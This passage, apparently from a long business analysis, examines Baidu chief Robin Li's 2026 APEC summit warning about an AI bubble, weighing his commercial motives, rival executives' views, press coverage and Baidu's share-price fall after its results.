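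Minor crashes and injuries are much more common, so Baidu could make a good case far sooner by publishing its figures for them alongside those for human drivers in the same cities. The results mention only an "excellent" safety record. The taxis may well be safer than human drivers, but there is little public evidence for the number ten, and Li used it while asking governments to open more roads to his cars.

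### What Li stands to gain and lose

Baidu sells the kind of help that Li recommends. It offers AI agents for offices and factories, and it sends engineers to fit AI into customers' operations. Baidu says they have done this for more than 100 different uses in finance, energy and manufacturing. An executive who believes that AI has failed because the company never reorganised is a likely customer for this service. Li's explanation also suits Baidu because it puts much of the blame for poor returns on the customer.

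The warning could also help Li explain Baidu's weak quarter, which looks less like a failure of management if the whole industry is struggling to turn AI into profit. Phoenix suggested that Li wanted to cool the industry himself before a burst bubble could hurt him. That is possible, but Phoenix offered no evidence, and Li had been making similar arguments since 2023, when Baidu's profits were much healthier.

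But Li was also casting doubt on the demand behind Baidu's cloud business, the only large part of the company that is growing. If customers conclude that AI doesn't pay, Baidu will lose customers it has borrowed heavily to serve. People rarely criticise what they are selling unless they believe the criticism, so this part of the warning deserves more trust than it would from a company that doesn't rent out chips.

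However, the admission put little of Baidu's business at risk. Li's largest customers had already signed for several years, and he urged everyone to use more advanced AI and never suggested buying less. He advised disappointed customers to keep the AI and change their own companies, which would protect Baidu's cloud revenue and create work for its engineers.

Li's interests therefore give the most reason to doubt his remedy and his claims about Baidu's products. They give less reason to doubt his statement that most companies have yet to earn more from AI, because that statement was awkward for his cloud business and broadly agrees with surveys Baidu did not run.

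## How executives, commentators and investors responded

Hu and Liu reported that Wang Xingxing of Unitree called AI in 2026 "most exciting" when Li called it "most urgent". They also reported that Wang thinks robots are close to a breakthrough and will then need far more computing power than most people imagine. If he is right, data centres could gain a large new group of customers.

### Wang's reasons for excitement

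The main obstacle for robots, Wang said, is generalisation, a model's ability to handle situations that were not in its training. A robot that has learned to load the dishwasher in one kitchen may be unable to do it in another. Wang wants one model and one robot that can go into any home and start work at once. He said that much more progress is happening than the public sees. He had seen signs of a tipping point this year and thought the breakthrough might come soon.

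Wang had also been considering what would matter most if the breakthrough came in 2027. Robot makers now build perhaps tens of thousands of machines a year. If customers wanted millions, or tens of millions, the makers would struggle to produce them, keep them reliable and repair them. Safety would also become a bigger problem as robots entered more real-world settings.

Hu and Liu conclude that the two men do not contradict each other, because Wang was asking when models will be good enough, while Li was asking why good models have not paid off. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) likewise attributes the contrast to their industries' different priorities. This explanation is mostly right, since a company can reasonably think that chatbots are good enough but robots are not.

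But Wang and Li differ on what is holding AI back. Wang thinks customers have to wait for a better product, whereas Li thinks his customers already have one and need to reorganise around it. If office agents have a milder form of the robots' problem and need new instructions for every department, then Li is blaming customers for a fault in the product.

Li also said on the panel that there is enough demand for AI but not enough time for people to understand it, according to Phoenix. His view is close to Wang's optimism but fits poorly with the Cheung Kong business school's survey, in which most Chinese industrial firms without AI said it did not suit their business.

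The robot boom Wang forecasts would do little for anyone who bought chips in 2026. If robot makers built 30,000 machines that year and doubled their output every year, they would reach about a million a year in 2031, when chips with a five-year life would be worn out. Training the robots' models could add some demand for chips sooner. Wang also sells robots, so he has as much reason to predict a boom in them as Li has to recommend reorganisation.

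### Other executives

Neither Hu and Liu nor the state newspapers China Daily and Global Times quote any other Chinese executive at the summit warning of an AI bubble. Robin Zeng asked Li about the quality of today's models, not the money going into them. Wang Chuanfu, who runs the carmaker BYD, talked about trade, saying that a "win-lose" approach cannot last and that BYD buys parts and does research in the countries where it sells, according to Liu and Li (2026) in *APEC CEO Summit shows why dialogue still beats barriers*. These accounts quote only a few speakers, mostly from the first of the two days, so others may have raised the subject too.

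China Daily also reported the views of executives at four foreign companies, apparently from interviews rather than the summit's stage. These companies use AI or build it into other products, and Li's warning depends on whether such companies profit from it. All four executives wanted practical benefits from AI, but none gave a figure for what it had earned or saved.

Poh-Yian Koh, the president of FedEx China, expressed the view closest to Li's test. She said the aim was "tangible improvements in business performance", not automation for its own sake. She also said companies need good data and connected systems, much as Li had said in May.

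Yang Ting, who manages the laboratory equipment maker Agilent in China, advised companies to "start with real challenges, demonstrate value and scale what works". This is more cautious than Li's advice to redesign the whole company. A firm that tries AI in one laboratory can compare it with another and stop if there is no gain, but after merging jobs and rewriting workflows across the company, it would have nothing to compare itself with and would find it expensive to go back. Li could reply that small trials are what he means by changing the motors without redesigning the factory.

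Fang Ling, who runs the train maker Alstom's Asia-Pacific business, gave a reason for slow adoption that Li did not mention. AI can help predict when equipment will fail, but a railway must test it in real operating conditions before using it widely, because mistakes can kill people. This delay has little to do with hierarchy, and removing it might do harm.

### How the press and the public read the warning

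Reuters' headline kept Li's condition that AI investment must deliver profits "to avoid bubble". AFP's *Head Of China's Baidu Warns of AI 'Bubble' Ahead of APEC Talks* (2026) linked the warning to doubts about the global investment boom, Nvidia's coming results and US-China talks. Phoenix went further than Li had, with a headline that translates as "if it doesn't make money, AI is a bubble".

Phoenix also summed up Li's message as a race won by whoever makes money first, regardless of whose model is bigger. This blurs the distinction between AI companies and their customers, and Li was asking about the customers' profits.

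State media mostly emphasised other subjects, especially cooperation, but did not suppress Robin Li's warning. A Global Times report quoted Wang Xingxing's call for cooperation but left out the warning. China Daily included it under the headline "Closer cooperation to unlock AI's potential". Xinhua published a video about the panel's "most" game with a short text that did not mention a bubble. Shenzhen TV, the host city's state broadcaster, put the warning in its headline.

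Phoenix argued that Li was competing to control the story people tell about AI, citing the fact that he spoke in public at a major summit. That is weak evidence, because he gave the warning while explaining his answer in a game that the panel's host had chosen.

A better argument for Phoenix's reading is that a company with a weak model benefits if people accept Li's claim that applications matter more than models. According to Phoenix's report on Baidu's results, some investors fear that Baidu has fallen behind Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and the preview of Ernie 5.5 Flash in November attracted much less interest than earlier versions. But Li was already making that claim in 2023, when he thought Baidu's model was among the best, so he probably believes it.

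In a post on the Chinese website Sina titled *李彦宏APEC谈AI泡沫 称AI价值在应用层*, the technology account Nice科技AI (2026) objected jokingly that AI may not have increased profits but has increased layoffs. A single post is not evidence of public opinion, and this one does not contradict Li, who was talking about revenue and profit.

The joke makes sense because cutting the wage bill may not raise a company's profit right away. Suppose a Chinese company dismisses ten people who each earn 120,000 yuan a year and have worked there for six years. It saves 1.2 million yuan a year in wages. At the usual rate of one month's pay for each year worked, it owes them 600,000 yuan in severance, and the AI that replaces them costs another 600,000 yuan a year, so profit does not change in the first year. In the second year there is no severance to pay, so profit rises by 600,000 yuan. The company then passes Li's test,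 which does not account for the ten workers' loss of their jobs.

No AI company or investor appears to have answered Li publicly in the days after the speech. *企业AI的分水岭时刻，来了* (2026), a Songguo Finance column on the business market for AI, came closest to a counterargument. Published on 20 November, it cited figures from Anthropic's prospectus. About 250 customers were each spending more than $10 million a year with Anthropic, for a combined total of at least $2.5 billion. They included nearly all of the ten largest companies in banking, pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and other industries.

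Anthropic's net revenue retention from business customers was 900 per cent, meaning that a group of customers was spending nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier, after accounting for cancellations. This is good evidence that Anthropic's existing customers are not giving up on AI, but they also need a larger benefit to justify the higher spending. For example, a bank whose yearly bill has risen from $2 million to $18 million is better off than before only if its yearly benefit has grown by more than $16 million. The prospectus figures do not show whether customers' benefits have grown more than their spending.

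### Baidu's share price

Baidu's shares fell sharply on the day of the speech, but they had begun falling before it. Baidu published its third-quarter results at 5 p.m. Hong Kong time on 16 November, after the Hong Kong market had closed, so investors reacted first in New York and then in Hong Kong on the 17th.

The table compares Baidu's change from the previous close with those of Alibaba and a wider index. Baidu's New York closing figures come from Phoenix, and the other New York figures come from two Eastmoney reports, one on popular shares and one titled *美股全线收跌，英伟达跌超4%* (2026). The Hong Kong figures come from JRJ's *港股三大指数全线低开，万国数据-SW跌10.56%* (2026) for the opening, Yicai's *港股午盘｜恒指跌0.77% 百度集团跌近7%* (2026) for midday, and Jwview's *港股收评* (2026) for the close.

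| Time | Baidu | Alibaba | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York close, 16 November | −5.37% | −3.98% | Nasdaq Composite −2.49% |
| Hong Kong opening, 17 November | −3.26% | −3.27% | Hang Seng Tech −1.09% |
| Hong Kong midday, 17 November | nearly −7% | nearly −5% | Hang Seng Tech −0.46% |
| Hong Kong close, 17 November | −5.78% | large fall | Hang Seng Tech −1.14% |

Li's speech could not have caused the fall in New York, because trading there had ended before he spoke. The fall in Hong Kong is harder to explain, since investors there were reacting to the results, the speech and other news on the same day. Baidu had already fallen by nearly 7 per cent when Caixin published its report of the panel, two minutes after the morning session ended at noon. The shares recovered slightly by the close. But people in the hall could have sold shares as soon as they heard Li that morning, so the timing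 does not rule out an effect.

If part of the fall was specific to Baidu, the company's results are a more plausible cause than Li's remarks. Share prices respond mainly to surprises, and Baidu's net profit was about 15 per cent below the 1.65 billion yuan the market expected, according to Dow Jones' *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026). Li's remarks contained little new, as he had raised the problem of flat profits five days earlier. Nobody has measured the two effects separately.

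Much of the fall was not specific to Baidu. Its shares opened in Hong Kong with almost exactly the same loss as those of Alibaba, which was due to publish its own results that week, and by midday the gap between them was about two percentage points. Some investors may have treated Baidu's results as bad news for Alibaba too, so the comparison may understate the effect of those results.

By midday, the Chinese chipmakers Hua Hong and Biren were up more than 9 per cent and SMIC nearly 9 per cent. Makers of the optical equipment that connects AI chips fell heavily. The chipmakers' rise suggests that Li had not persuaded investors that customers would stop paying for AI, though these shares may have risen for other reasons, such as new American export restrictions that would help Chinese suppliers.

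Before the Hong Kong market opened, investors had also received two other pieces of worrying AI news, both in JRJ's morning summary and each with more figures than Li's speech. SemiAnalysis, the research firm, had cut its forecast for worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 by 40 per cent, from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, had warned that the world economy was relying too heavily on the AI industry. The IMF put circular financing among AI companies, in which a supplier might fund a customer that then buys its products, at slightly more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it supported by debt.

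Baidu's shares closed at HK$70.90, their lowest close in five years and 56 per cent below their January peak. A single day's news explains little of the decline since January. The shares opened lower again on 18 November, the day IT-Times' *Baidu Q4-Prognose* (2026) reported that analysts at an investment bank expected another marked fall in profit in the fourth quarter.

Chinese shares in New York also fell on 17 November, with the Nasdaq Golden Dragon index down 1.89 per cent, according to Securities Times. Nvidia rose more than 4 per cent in after-hours trading once it published its results, as buyers there gave more weight to its sales than to any doubts about its customers' customers.

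### Earlier Chinese warnings

Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, had warned of a different bubble in March 2025, when he told an HSBC investment conference in Hong Kong that he saw the beginnings of one in data-centre construction. He worried that some developers were raising money to build without having customers lined up, and he was astonished by the sums under discussion in the United States. Alibaba had announced its own large investment plan only a month earlier, but Tsai was objecting only to speculative building.

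Tsai feared data centres without customers, whereas Li doubts that the customers they have will gain enough to stay.

In November 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned about humanoid robots, which is Wang Xingxing's industry. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that China had more than 150 companies making them, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She wanted to prevent a flood of very similar products that would leave less room for research. Her concern is closer to Robin Li's 2023 complaint about 238 language models than to his warning in Shenzhen.

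The robot market could be overcrowded even if every bank and factory profited from AI software. It could also stay overcrowded after the breakthrough Wang expects, because a model that works in any home would help his competitors too if they could buy or copy it.
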